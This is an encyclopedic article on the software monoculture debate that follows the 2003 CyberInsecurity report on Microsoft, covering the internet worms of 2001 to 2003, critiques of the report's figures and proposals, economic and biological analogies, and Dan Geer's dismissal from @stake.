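# The software monoculture security debate since the 2003 report on Microsoft

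## Windows, internet worms and the idea of a software monoculture before 2003

A software monoculture is a population of computers with software so similar that one flaw exposes most of them. The idea reached a wide public on 24 September 2003, when seven security specialists published *CyberInsecurity*, a paper on the dominance of Microsoft Windows (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They argued that near-universal use of one company's product had become a danger to national security, because a single attack could disable most computers at once. Critics replied that uniform systems are easier to configure and repair, and that variety is expensive and protects little. The debate has continued since those versions of Windows were replaced, and now extends to foundation models, the large AI models trained on broad data that serve as the base for many products.

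The 2003 paper followed two years of damaging worms and a long antitrust case against Microsoft, and its central idea was already at least six years old.

### Flaws, exploits, patches and worms

An operating system, such as Windows, Linux or Apple's Mac OS, manages a computer's hardware and lets other programs run. Together with the software that depends on it, it forms a platform. Programs as large as operating systems contain mistakes, and they were getting larger. In *Information Security*, testimony to a House subcommittee on behalf of the US General Accounting Office, Dacey (2003) put Windows 2000 at about 35 million lines of code, compared with 15 million for Windows 95. He also cited estimates of up to 20 flaws per thousand lines, which would mean as many as 700,000 flaws in Windows 2000. Most flaws do not affect security. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, either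 in the code or in how the software was set up. Dacey counted 11,155 publicly reported software vulnerabilities between 1995 and the middle of 2003.

An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a software change, issued by the maker, that removes a vulnerability. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer with what Wassenaar and Blaser (2002), in *Contagion on the Internet*, call "little or no user interaction". They use "virus" only for code that inserts itself into other programs, though the trade press of the time used both words for the same outbreaks.

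On 28 June 2003, a research group called Last Stage of Delirium told Microsoft about a vulnerability in the part of Windows that handles requests from one computer to run something on another. Microsoft confirmed it within hours and issued a patch on 16 July. Nine days later another group, Xfocus, published code that exploited it. On 11 August, 26 days after the patch came out, somebody released a worm called Blaster, which by Dacey's account infected more than 120,000 unpatched computers in its first 36 hours.

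### Windows in 2003 and the worms that struck it

Almost all desktop computers ran Windows. Geer and colleagues cite the research firm IDC, which found that Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software (software for users' own machines rather than servers) sold in the United States in 2002, and OneStat, an online researcher, which put Windows' market share above 97 percent. Neither figure is much of a guide to the servers that ran websites and company databases.

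The Nimda worm appeared on 18 September 2001. CERT/CC (2001), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that collected reports of attacks, reported that it spread through email, shared network folders, doctored web pages, holes in Microsoft's web server, and back doors left by earlier worms. Previewing an infected email was enough to infect a vulnerable machine. The worm could infect every desktop version of Windows from 95 to 2000.

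Slammer was much simpler and much faster. On 25 January 2003 it began sending copies of itself, each a single 404-byte packet, to random internet addresses. Any machine that received one became a sender too if it ran Microsoft's SQL Server database, or the desktop version, without a patch released six months earlier. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) calculated from monitored traffic that the worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. It carried no destructive code, but the flood of packets and the stalled databases caused flight cancellations and put cash machines out of action. Dacey also lists an emergency call centre and two systems at a nuclear power plant among those affected.

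Two more worms spread in August 2003. Blaster crashed computers, forced Maryland's Motor Vehicle Administration to close, and carried instructions to flood the website from which Windows users downloaded patches, but Microsoft took the site down before the attack. Sobig.F spread by email, and CERT/CC's *W32/Sobig.F Worm* (2003) lists the subject lines meant to get people to open the attachment, including "Your details" and "Wicked screensaver". In RCPmag's *Sobig.F Is Fastest Spreading Virus Yet* (2003), Mikko Hypponen of the security firm F-Secure said the year was starting to look as bad as 2001, the worst on record.

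Identical targets made it easier for Slammer and Blaster to spread. Both worms used a buffer overflow, which is possible when a program sets aside a fixed stretch of memory for some input and never checks that the input fits. The attacker sends too much, and the surplus overwrites neighbouring memory, including the address to which the program will jump next. If the new address leads to the attacker's own instructions, the computer runs them. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, call such exploits brittle. The attacker has to know how far the jump address lies from the start of the buffer and exactly where the hostile instructions are. Both are the same in identical copies of a program, so an exploit that works on one copy will probably work on thousands. Nimda relied on other kinds of flaws but had the same advantage. As Geer and colleagues put it,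 "these worms did not have to guess much about the target computers".

Sobig.F depended less on this. It relied on people behaving alike, and the common platform mattered mainly because the attachment was a Windows program.

Some of the numbers in the 2003 paper are imprecise. Geer and colleagues write that Nimda and Slammer attacked millions of Windows-based computers. Dacey writes that Nimda reportedly infected hundreds of thousands, and Moore and colleagues measured at least 75,000 Slammer infections, the figure given above. Perhaps "attacked" includes machines that the worms probed but failed to enter.

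Slammer is also an awkward example for an argument about desktops, since its victims shared a database product that only a small fraction of Windows computers ran. Moore and colleagues thought the damage would probably have been far worse if the worm had used a more widespread vulnerability. They added that a worm this fast could take over a population of 20,000 machines in under an hour, although people had previously assumed that groups so small were fairly safe. The size of a uniform population seems to limit how much harm a worm can do, but to matter less for whether it can spread at all.

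Market share is also a rough guide because a worm can infect only machines with the particular flaw it exploits. CERT/CC (2003) lists four systems vulnerable to Blaster: Windows NT 4.0, 2000, XP and Server 2003. The list does not include the older home versions, 95, 98 and ME, so Blaster could infect a new office server or a new home PC but not an older home computer. Cisco had a monoculture too, with about 82 percent of the world market for routers, the machines that direct internet traffic. In July 2003 it announced a vulnerability that could let an intruder shut its routers down, and working exploit code appeared online within days. Cisco had warned the government before the announcement, and agencies installed patches under a deadline. Dacey testified that nobody had reported a successful attack by 5 September.

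### Potatoes, cotton and computers

The term "monoculture" predates the 2003 report, though Ward (2003), in *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk*, a news story from the day the report came out, calls it new. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, a 2005 column, Geer admits that the seven "invented nothing" and guesses that Stephanie Forrest first used the word, in 1997. Her paper with Somayaji and Ackley contains the idea but not the word.

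Forrest and colleagues began with the benefits of sameness. Identical machines behave consistently, run the same programs, and make it easier to find faults and distribute new software. Each of these benefits becomes a weakness when the machines share an error. If attackers had to craft every intrusion for one particular machine, they reasoned, breaking in would take so much effort that only sites with valuable information would be worth attacking, and those sites could afford stronger protection. They had a precedent in the Morris worm of 1988, which stopped about a tenth of the computers then on the internet. Investigators noticed the following year that it could infect only a few types of machine. Forrest and colleagues proposed automatically varying the hidden details of each copy of a program, and they tried this on Linux.

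Paul Strassmann, a former chief information officer who lectured at the National Defense University, brought the term "software monoculture" into the discussion and applied it to Microsoft. In *Microsoft*, a column for the trade paper *Computerworld*, Strassmann (1998) warned that such a monoculture would sooner or later make a universal crash feasible, and that somebody would cause one deliberately. His evidence for Microsoft's dominance was its share of all profits earned by publicly traded software firms, which had grown from 23.7 percent in 1987 to 55.6 percent in 1997. That figure measures market power but gives little indication of how many computers have the same flaw. He wanted buyers to demand insurance-backed warranties against vulnerabilities, and did not want government inspectors.

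A farmer who plants one variety everywhere gets a large, predictable harvest until a pest or disease arrives that the variety can't resist, and then every field fails together. The comparison with software treats the computer as the plant, its software as the variety, and the exploit as the pest or disease. Schneier (2010), one of the seven who wrote the 2003 report, uses the most common example, the Irish potato famine, in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. Strassmann, in *the pernicious characteristics of monocultures*, an essay for the television series *Frontline*, writes that by the early 1840s almost half the Irish population lived almost entirely on potatoes, mostly of one or two high-yielding varieties, and that about 1.1 million people died after the blight came in 1845. John Quarterman, another of the seven, used cotton as his example in the online journal *First Monday* in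 2002. The boll weevil, a beetle, ruined the one-crop economy of much of the American South and has cost growers more than $22 billion, by the estimate of the US Department of Agriculture's research service (USDA ARS). The potato famine combines two separate problems, however. The potatoes all died because they were alike, which corresponds to a flaw that all computers share. The poor also had nothing else to eat, which corresponds to a society with no other way to do what its computers do.

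People who ran networks accepted the monoculture argument before the 2003 paper appeared. Four days after the Slammer worm, Peter (2003), a contributor to a network operators' mailing list, recommended Quarterman's essay as the best account of the problem.

Wassenaar and Blaser, microbiologists writing to a journal of infectious disease, observed that a computer with a different operating system is usually a dead-end host. A Windows worm may reach a Macintosh, but it cannot run there or spread further, just as few biological viruses infect many species. An "electronic monoculture" has few such hosts. They blamed Microsoft's weak protection as well as its popularity, and acknowledged that uniformity made sharing files easy. They also considered releasing benign worms that would close security holes as they spread, but expected these to clog the network. In August 2003 somebody released a worm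 of roughly this kind, Welchia, which entered computers through the hole that Blaster had exploited and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its traffic disrupted parts of the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs.

Microsoft had answered the monoculture argument well before Geer and colleagues wrote. In *monocultures are for potatoes, not computers*, published on the *Frontline* site, Lipner and Schmidt replied to Strassmann on the company's behalf. They pointed out that a farmer cannot alter a potato in the ground, whereas a software maker can change its product as soon as a threat appears, and millions of users can install the change the next day. They compared computers instead to a fleet of trucks, whose operator chooses a few models and learns to maintain them well. They also denied that there was a monoculture, because the internet's servers and network equipment came from many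 companies. They added that supposedly independent Unix and Linux systems shared components, such as the mail program Sendmail, and therefore shared vulnerabilities. This last point is a good one, and it applies to any plan to improve security by buying from several suppliers. The first point depends on users installing the change, and many had not done so when Slammer later spread.

### The antitrust case and the CCIA

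Strassmann's 1998 column appeared during the trial of a lawsuit that the US Department of Justice and a group of states had filed against Microsoft that May. They charged that Microsoft used its hold on PC operating systems to suppress competitors, above all the maker of the Netscape web browser. In 2000 the trial judge ordered the company split in two. An appeals court threw out the order in 2001 but agreed that Microsoft had unlawfully protected a monopoly, and a 2002 settlement left the company whole but restricted its conduct. Strassmann wanted security to count in the case against Microsoft. Others thought security might be a reason not to break up the company. An article in the Hoover Digest complained that nobody had asked what a breakup would do to national security, and suggested that the country's defence against attack might depend on a strong American information industry.

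The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the trade group that published the 2003 paper, was a party to this quarrel, and its members included Microsoft's competitors. The CCIA wrote in its introduction to the paper that it had warned of the security dangers of software monopolies during the American proceedings, and had later urged the European Union to prevent a software "monoculture". It also accused Microsoft of repeatedly adding features to Windows to shut out competitors, and said the resulting complexity made the software insecure. Nimda lends this some support. The flaw that let the worm run from a previewed message was in Internet Explorer, the browser at the centre of the antitrust case, and it exposed any mail program that used a vulnerable version of the browser to display messages.

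CCIA's record made the paper easy to dismiss. MCPmag's *Does Microsoft's "Monopoly" Threaten Computing?* (2003), published the next day in a magazine for Microsoft-certified professionals, treated it as one more attack on Microsoft. CCIA maintained that it and the seven had reached their conclusions independently. CCIA's interest in the matter is a good reason to check the paper's figures, but it has little bearing on the underlying idea, which Forrest and colleagues had set out in 1997 without mentioning Microsoft.

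## What the 2003 report argued and proposed

*CyberInsecurity* combines a general argument about populations of identical computers with a case against Microsoft. The general argument could be right even if Microsoft's software were as good as anyone's. Perry Metzger said in the authors' conference call with reporters, which Ward covered, that if every machine on earth ran Apple's Mac OS X, "it would be the same problem".

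### Spare copies and shared flaws

Geer and colleagues began with society's dependence on networked computers. Power supply, food distribution, air traffic control, emergency services and banking all need them, so an attack that disables the computers can stop the services too. They thought a government should not wait for deaths before acting on a risk of that size.

They then argue that only two kinds of attack could threaten a whole society. An attacker might strike something unique and indispensable, such as a military computer or an airport's flight control, or start a cascade failure, in which each affected computer passes the harm on to others. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003), a short exchange in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*, Geer describes how an attack turns a computer "from victim into attacker", much as an infected person becomes infectious.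 He calls every other security event a private tragedy. He has kept to this list since. The Cipher Brief interviewed him for *An Exclusive Chat with Cyber Legend Dan Geer* after a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world in 2024. He again named single points of failure and cascades as the only risks to national security.

A country can list its unique assets and pay to guard them. Geer and colleagues believed that advanced countries had mostly done so, so they concentrated on cascading failures. They were probably too confident, because the Slammer worm had already disrupted an emergency call centre. A cascade among ordinary machines could also reach the kinds of assets that countries guard if those assets ran the same software.

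Engineers usually protect a service by duplicating it. If two servers each break down on one day in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, both will be out of action on only about one day in 10,000. This calculation fails when the breakdowns share a cause. An attacker whose exploit works on one server can use it on every identical copy, however many there are. Geer and colleagues conclude that duplication protects against random faults, but that protection against cascades requires diversification, by which they mean using more than one kind of device and more than one brand of operating system. In a later essay, *A Rubicon*, Geer goes further and argues that spare copies add to the risk when the opponent can think, because each copy reproduces the vulnerability.

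The argument applies to common-mode failures as well as cascades. In a common-mode failure, several systems fail at the same time from one shared cause, even if nothing spreads between them. The CrowdStrike crash was a common-mode failure in which no computer passed the fault to another. A worm like Slammer causes a common-mode failure through a cascade. Diversification should help against both, because a computer without the flaw neither fails nor infects others.

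Using a mix of systems helps only under two conditions, which *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* assumes without much argument. The first is that the systems don't share the flaw. Microsoft's Lipner and Schmidt had already pointed out that supposedly independent systems often contained the same components. The second is that the surviving computers can do some of the lost work. If a hospital keeps its patient records on the half of its machines that failed, the other half will be of little use.

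"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" argued that the danger was growing fastest where defence was weakest. Specialists looked after the core of the internet, but most new computers belonged to homes and offices, where each year's machines were more powerful and the average user knew less. It compared users to airline passengers, who should not need to understand aerodynamics. An attacker could take over these machines and use their computing power without paying for it.

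Some readers agreed that the Microsoft monoculture was dangerous but doubted the report's explanation of why. Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed that it threatened national security, but also agreed with a sceptical article in *The Register*, a technology news site. According to the article, the problem was the flawed design of Windows, which its ubiquity made worse, and a well-designed monoculture could in theory avoid cascading failures. That would be true of an operating system with no serious vulnerabilities, but nobody had written one. Good design makes a disaster less likely but does not reduce the damage if one happens.

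### The case against Microsoft

Lock-in means that switching is hard enough to keep customers with a product they might otherwise leave. Geer and colleagues trace both lock-in and insecurity to the way Microsoft connected its programs to Windows and to one another. They describe these connections as so complex and poorly documented that competitors could not use them, while Microsoft could change them at will. People therefore had trouble moving to another system if their documents were in Microsoft Office formats or their correspondents used Office.

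"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" argued that Microsoft chose this design and did not need it. Apple's browser, Safari, shared its page-drawing code with other programs, just as Internet Explorer did, but Apple kept that code in an ordinary library that it could easily replace. Microsoft promoted modular programming inside the company. The report concluded that Microsoft gave up good practice wherever following it would have made a component easy for a competitor to replace.

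"CyberInsecurity" next argues that integration makes software more complex and that complexity leads to flaws. If nobody understands more than a fraction of a system, nobody can predict all the ways into it, and a defender must block every way in while an attacker needs only one. The paper adds that programmers take more care over a module that must handle input from unknown software than over one they expect to communicate only with trusted modules. Making everything automatic for unskilled users added more complexity, mostly on the machines with the least skilled owners.

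*CyberInsecurity* argues that patching could not keep up with the flaws in Microsoft's software. Microsoft had issued 39 patches by 16 September 2003, or one every six or seven days. Many home users did not know how to install them, and the operators of critical systems would not risk an untested change, so known vulnerabilities piled up in both groups' systems. The Slammer worm supports this argument well, since it spread months after the patch for it came out. The paper also argues that Windows had become so complex that fixing one flaw tended to create another. As proof, it says that Microsoft's patches regularly introduced new flaws. But patches for simpler software sometimes do that too, and the paper does not count how many flaws the patches removed and how many they added.

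Geer and colleagues also distrusted Microsoft's planned remedy, a "trusted computing" system called Palladium, in which cryptography would let programs check one another before they communicated. They predicted a version of Outlook that would connect only to Microsoft's own mail server, "all in the name of keeping the user safe". This would better protect customers against viruses but also make it harder for them to switch to a competitor.

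The seven did not fully agree about who was to blame. The paper says that a company that maintains a monoculture through lock-in is responsible when the monoculture fails. On the call with reporters, Bruce Schneier said, "I wouldn't put any of the blame on Microsoft", and expected a remedy to come from businesses that recognised the problem. Years later, in *Software Monoculture*, Schneier reduced the paper to two claims, that software monocultures are dangerous and that Microsoft is the most dangerous company because it has created the largest one. This summary leaves out the paper's argument about complexity.

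### Checking the figures

The paper seems precise largely because of its calculations, but several of them are wrong. Geer and colleagues estimate that the number of connected computers rises by 50 percent a year, while the power that a given sum buys doubles every eighteen months. They conclude that total computing power on the internet grows "by a factor of 2.7 per annum", or doubles every ten months. But doubling every ten months means growing by a factor of 2.3 a year. Multiplying 1.5 by 1.59, the yearly equivalent of an eighteen-month doubling, gives 2.4, so the ten-month figure is about right but 2.7 is too high.

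The report makes a larger mistake in its treatment of network value, for which it uses two rules of thumb. Under Metcalfe's law, the value of a network grows with the square of its membership, because the number of possible pairs grows at roughly that rate. Under Reed's law, it grows as 2^N, where N is the number of members. Reed (1999), in *That Sneaky Exponential*, reasoned that N people can form 2^N − N − 1 different groups of two or more, so each new member roughly doubles the total.

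The report correctly says that if membership rises by half in a year, Metcalfe's law gives a growth factor of 1.5 squared, or about 2.3. For Reed's law, it uses 1.5 as the exponent and gets 2 to the power 1.5, or 2.8. The correct factor is 2 to the power N/2, where N is the number of members before the increase. Ten people can form 1,013 groups and fifteen can form 32,752, which is 32 times as many. A factor of 2.8 would be right only for a network that grew from three members to 4.5. For the whole internet, the formula gives a number too large to be meaningful.

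Reed knew that the formula could not describe what people would pay, since money and attention grow only in proportion to the number of people. Odlyzko and Tilly argue in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law* that even the square of the number of users overstates a network's value, although Gwern finds in *Metcalfe's Law* that data on companies such as Facebook fit the square quite well. The dispute hardly matters here, because Geer and colleagues wanted to show that harmful communications grow along with useful ones, and no law about the number of possible groups can show what fraction of messages are attacks.

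*CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* assumes that complexity is proportional to the square of code volume. It states that the code of Windows NT, the version for businesses, grew by 35 percent a year and its complexity by 80 percent. This is correct on that assumption, because 1.35 squared is 1.82. It also states that the code of Internet Explorer grew by 220 percent a year and its complexity by 380 percent. The 380 percent comes from squaring 2.2, but code that grows by 220 percent ends the year at 3.2 times its original size. Since 3.2 squared is 10.2, complexity would rise by more than 900 percent.

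The growth rates appear to come from a slide by Nathan Myhrvold, a Microsoft executive. *Spending Moore's Dividend* (Larus, 2008) reproduces the slide, which gives 33.9 percent a year for Windows NT and 221 percent for the browser, with a doubling time of 216 days. That doubling time works out at a factor of 3.2 a year, which rules out the other reading, that the browser merely grew to 2.2 times its size. The slip therefore weakened the report's case. The growth rates were also out of date by 2003. Larus, a Microsoft researcher, reports that the growth of Windows slowed sharply soon after Myhrvold's talk, and that the Linux kernel grew in much the same way. This counts against the claim that Microsoft's growth rates were "indisputably industry outliers".

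Finally, *CyberInsecurity* puts Microsoft's operating systems at four to six times the size of competing ones. It squares this ratio to get 15 to 35 times the complexity (strictly, 16 to 36) and assumes that the software has 15 to 35 times as many flaws. The ratio depends on what counts as the competing system. Wheeler (2001), in *More Than a Gigabuck*, counted over 30 million lines of code in Red Hat Linux 7.1, a popular package that included a web browser, a database and an image editor along with the operating system. Windows 2000, at about 35 million lines, was only a sixth larger. The Linux kernel alone had fewer than 2.5 million lines, so Windows 2000 was at least fourteen times as large, and squaring that would predict about 200 times as many flaws.

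Actual counts of vulnerabilities do not follow the square. In 2005 Alhazmi, Malaiya and Ray, in *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Systems*, compared code size with the number of vulnerabilities known at the time:

| System | Lines of code (millions) | Known vulnerabilities | Per million lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 95 | 15 | 50 | 3.3 |
| Windows 98 | 18 | 66 | 3.7 |
| Windows NT 4.0 | 16 | 179 | 11.2 |
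| Windows 2000 | 35 | 170 | 4.9 |
| Windows XP | 40 | 88 | 2.2 |
| Red Hat Linux 6.2 | 17 | 118 | 6.9 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.1 | 30 | 164 | 5.5 |

Windows 2000 had almost the same number of vulnerabilities as Red Hat 7.1. The counts for newer systems were still rising, and by mid-2006 Colorado State University (2006) reported 173 for Windows XP and 250 for Windows 2000. Still, XP had a vulnerability density close to that of Windows 95 and 98, which suggests that flaws grew roughly in proportion to code. Alhazmi and colleagues warn against ranking Windows and Linux by these figures, because undiscovered vulnerabilities matter too and people search harder in popular software. The numbers are too rough to show which system was safer, but a gap of 15 to 35 times should be visible in them. In a large telecommunications system, Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013) found that size did not help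 predict which parts would contain faults.

Windows NT 4.0 is the outlier in the table, with over three times as many vulnerabilities as Windows 95 in about the same amount of code. Alhazmi and colleagues suggest that more of its code dealt with outside connections, because it was a server system, and that testers may have examined it more thoroughly. If exposure to outside connections is what matters, a narrower version of the complaint about integration still holds, because building a browser into an operating system gives outsiders more code to attack. Nimda exploited such code when it ran from previewed emails.

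None of this weakens the general argument. For an attacker to disable most computers at once, the computers must share at least one serious vulnerability, and the attacker must find it and reach them before their owners install a patch. Slammer needed only one flaw. If Windows had twice as many flaws as Linux, or 35 times as many, that would affect how often such attacks came and how much blame Microsoft deserved, but not how many machines one attack could disable.

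### What the authors wanted done

Ward reported that the authors offered few solutions on the call, which Schneier explained by saying, "We're speaking as scientists, not as policy people." They also declined to discuss servers, Ward noted, where Microsoft did not have even a majority. The paper itself proposes much more specific remedies. Most are meant to reduce lock-in, on the theory that customers would use several platforms if leaving Windows were easier.

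*CyberInsecurity* proposed that governments, at a minimum, make Microsoft publish the specifications through which the main parts of Windows and Office communicate. Microsoft would also have to let other companies supply replacement parts, as they already did for hardware, and agree future specifications with the rest of the industry, as internet engineers do. A stronger measure would forbid Microsoft to release Office for Windows until it had equally good versions for Linux and Mac OS. Better still, according to the report, would be to separate Office into its component programs so that outsiders could examine the connections between them.

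"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" rejected splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, as the trial judge had ordered in 2000, arguing that this would just create "two monopolies rather than one". Almost everyone would still run Windows and Office, so a flaw in either would expose as many computers as before, and customers would find it no easier to leave.

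The same reasoning is a problem for the report's own plan. If Office ran on every platform, more people could leave Windows, but a flaw in Office might then expose users of Linux and Mac OS as well. The country would have a smaller operating system monoculture but a wider one in applications. Published specifications avoid this better than ported programs because they let different companies write different software for the same documents.

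The 2003 report also argued that Microsoft should pay for failures. Users harmed by security flaws should have an effective right to sue, and in extreme cases the law should treat the flaw as an offence in itself. Where nobody could remove a risk, insurance or penalties should transfer its cost, at a price that reflected how much would still be working if the monoculture failed. Geer returned to this idea with Jardine and Leverett in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (2020). The paper argues that insurers should consider market concentration when pricing cyber insurance, and that operators of critical systems should avoid connecting those systems to everything else.

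If governments could not change Microsoft's behaviour, the report proposed that they impose diversity directly by allowing no operating system to run on more than 50 percent of the computers in a government or a critical industry. It claimed that this rule "would moot monoculture risk". That is too strong, since an attack on one of two equally common systems could still disable half the computers in a government. Geer later cited simulations in which the risk of general collapse jumps once about 40 percent of computers are alike. If the simulations are right, the 50 percent cap was too high.

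The report also does not explain what counts as one operating system. If each version of Windows counted separately, Microsoft could keep nearly the whole market and still obey the rule. Alhazmi and colleagues found that Windows 98 inherited most of the vulnerabilities discovered early in Windows 95, while most of those in XP were its own. A regulator would therefore need to know how much code two products share, which cannot be reliably judged from their names. An industry-wide cap would also allow each company to run a single system. Half the banks might then fail completely while the other half kept working, which may be better or worse than every bank losing half its machines.

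Geer and colleagues admit that security was so bad that one might want Microsoft "as the head of a command structure", able to impose improvements on everyone at once. They answer this objection by saying that customers would pay lower prices and see more innovation without a monopoly. That may be true, but it does not address whether one company in command could secure the world's computers faster than several competing companies could.

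Udell liked the proposals and asked, "But how do we get there?" He expected competition from open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, to do more than legislation. The following summer, Geer debated Microsoft's Scott Charney, who opposed forced diversity. In his opening statement, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, Geer (2004) said the danger was avoidable but conceded that escaping it was "neither cheap nor easy".

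### Why buyers might choose a monoculture anyway

Geer wrote in the *IEEE Security & Privacy* exchange, which appeared after he had lost his job at the security firm @stake, that farm monocultures need ever more fertiliser, pesticide and surveillance. He thought the corresponding hidden cost for computers was the labour of system administrators. Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft replied that diversity was the expensive option, because a company with several kinds of computer must buy, run and maintain them all, and must write its custom programs several times over. He noted that airlines do not acquire different types of aircraft in case a design defect grounds one of them. Neither man gave figures to support his argument.

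Aucsmith's airline is a sensible business, but if every airline in a country bought the same model, one defect would ground all the country's aircraft. The computer scientist Ed Felten explained why buyers might bring about such a result in *Monoculture*, a February 2004 post on Freedom to Tinker, a blog that Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) hosts. He starts from what he calls the monoculture penalty, which is the extra harm a popular product suffers from worms and viruses because attackers prefer a common target and a worm that tries machines at random hits a vulnerable one more often. Buyers who understand this have a reason to prefer something rarer, and if the penalty is large enough, they will break up the monoculture without government help.

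The security penalty for using a popular product will often be too small to outweigh the benefit of software that works with everyone else's. A monoculture may then be efficient, meaning that its benefits outweigh its harms, and the market outcome may be the right one. Felten gives three reasons for doubt. A monoculture often goes with a monopoly, and monopolists tend to be less efficient than competing firms. Researchers might find a way to make software compatible without the shared risk. And each new buyer of a popular product raises the penalty for everyone who already uses it. Economists call this kind of harm to people outside a transaction an externality.

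To illustrate the externality with invented numbers, suppose each additional user of a product raises every user's expected yearly loss from worms by one cent. With 1,000 users, each expects to lose $10 a year. The next buyer considers their own expected loss of about $10, but has no reason to consider the extra cent of loss they add for each of the 1,000 existing users, which also totals $10. The existing users have no practical way to pay newcomers to stay away. Felten concludes that people will be "too eager" to buy the popular product.

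That does not always follow, because compatibility is an externality too. If each new user is worth three cents a year to every existing user because they can exchange files, the newcomer brings the others $30 of benefit and $10 of harm. Buyers would then be less eager than they should be. Felten told a reader who had raised such benefits that he had meant to include them in his remark that compatibility might outweigh the security costs. His conclusion that buyers are too eager still holds only if the harm to others exceeds the benefit, and he had no measurements of either. He ended by recommending the problem to economists.

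Felten's argument improves on the 2003 paper in one respect, its explanation of the monoculture. Geer and colleagues attribute the monoculture to lock-in, which implies that customers who were free to leave would choose a variety of platforms. If Felten is right, buyers with perfect freedom and full information might still choose the same one, and opening up Microsoft's interfaces would not be enough to prevent that. The case for a cap or a charge on popular systems would then rest on the harm that users do to one another, whatever Microsoft did.

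One reader commented below the post that people face the drawbacks of using Linux or a Macintosh every day, while the harm from monoculture comes later, when it is harder to change course. Another objected to treating compatibility as a benefit of monoculture, because common standards for email, web pages and images let different programs work together and so make it easier to do without a monoculture. This is also the best argument for publishing specifications as a remedy, since doing so could provide some of the compatibility Felten described without the shared flaws.

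### Geer's honeybees

By 2007 Geer had accepted that monoculture had advantages. In ACM Queue's *The Evolution of Security*, he called the choice between computers that are all alike and computers that are all different the "most head-scratching question" in the subject. An organisation might be able to manage identical computers with automation on an industrial scale, but no single attack can disable computers that are all different. He named easier administration as the main attraction of monoculture, though in 2003 he had counted administrators' labour as one of its hidden costs.

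Geer judges the choice by total cost. The more an organisation spends on protection, the less it spends on cleaning up after failures. The best policy has the lowest sum of the two, so the right number of security failures is greater than zero. Geer calls this a "minimax" solution, but in decision theory the word usually means minimising the worst possible loss. An organisation that minimises its expected total cost may accept a small chance of losing every computer if uniformity saves enough money in ordinary years, while one that minimises its worst loss will not. Geer's cost curve therefore cannot show that diversity is better without an estimate of how likely such a disaster is and how much it would cost.

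Geer looked to nature for the estimate. Most social insect queens mate with one male, but a honeybee queen mates with about twelve. To find them she must leave the hive, where she may get lost or be eaten by a bird, and the colony is in danger if she does not return. Evolution would probably not have preserved such a risky habit without a large benefit, which Geer thought was resistance to disease. Honeybee colonies live through the winter with their food stores and germs, in warm, crowded conditions that suit infection. He cited an experiment in which colonies with one father and colonies with many were equally likely to become infected, but those with many lost fewer workers and varied less in their results. Their advantage was greater when the disease was more virulent.

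Genetic diversity among the bees reduced the damage from infection without keeping it out, much as diversification is supposed to do for computers. The bees could still cooperate, since workers with different fathers all communicate through the same chemical signals. Geer compares these signals to a shared protocol, which fits the 2003 report's demand for common standards.

The comparison is weaker as evidence about the costs of diversity. Geer infers that the honeybee's level of diversity must be close to the best available, because nature is economical, and he says that anyone who doubts nature's guidance on computing should now have to prove it. He also admits that the reasoning is speculative. Even if bees have found the best balance for bees, the best balance for a company could easily be different. Bees have to make dangerous flights to get their diversity, while a company has to pay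 for extra staff, training and software. A company can also install patches, and a colony has no equivalent.

The bees also differ from the 2003 proposals in that the workers in a colony all belong to one species and have nearly the same bodies, varying in details that come from different fathers. A closer equivalent in computing would be a single operating system with small differences between copies, which Forrest and colleagues had proposed in 1997. That would not require a rival to Windows.

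## Dan Geer's dismissal and the official response

Geer presented *CyberInsecurity* in Washington on 24 September 2003, at the annual caucus of the CCIA, the trade group that published it. The next day the security firm @stake, where he was chief technology officer, announced that he no longer worked there. Microsoft paid @stake for consulting, including checks of some Microsoft code for security problems.

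### The dismissal

*@stake Uproots Geer's Career After Anti-Microsoft Report* (Weisman, 2003) quotes @stake's statement. The company said that it had not sanctioned Geer's part in the report or the report's release, and that the report's "values and opinions" did not match its own. It dated his departure to Tuesday 23 September, the day before the release.

That date is hard to reconcile with Geer's conference call with reporters on the Wednesday morning. He gave @stake as his employer on the call but said that he was speaking only for himself, according to Fisher (2003), in *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims*. In Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* (2003), people close to the situation said that @stake had backdated the dismissal to distance itself further from the report.

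Accounts differ on when Geer heard the news. *Technology Firm With Ties to Microsoft Fires Executive Over Criticism* (Bridis, 2003) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that @stake executives fired him by telephone on Thursday morning. *Critique of Microsoft eyed in firing* (Fitzgerald, 2003) reports that Geer said he learned on Wednesday. In *CEO Responds on Firing* (Verton, 2003), @stake's chief executive, James Mobley, said that Geer left several of his calls unreturned and rang back after the release, and that he told Geer then, before the company's public statement. Mobley's account fits either day. No account says that Geer learned of his dismissal on Tuesday, so it seems to have been backdated to that day. Only unnamed sources give a motive for the backdating.

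@stake's officials told Fisher that they did not know about the paper until its publication. But Sean Sundwall, a Microsoft spokesman, told Fitzgerald that @stake had contacted Microsoft late on Tuesday night to say it was disappointed in the report and that Geer did not speak for the company. @stake's spokeswoman, Lona Therrien, said she knew nothing about that. If Sundwall was right, someone at @stake knew about the paper at least several hours before it was published. Perhaps the firm also decided on Tuesday night to dismiss Geer, which would make the official date a little less odd.

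@stake did not give a consistent reason for dismissing Geer. Its statement objected to the report's opinions, but an official speaking anonymously told Computerworld that the content was not the issue. The official said that Geer, as a corporate officer, should have known Microsoft was a client, and called it a matter of "ethics and respect for clients".

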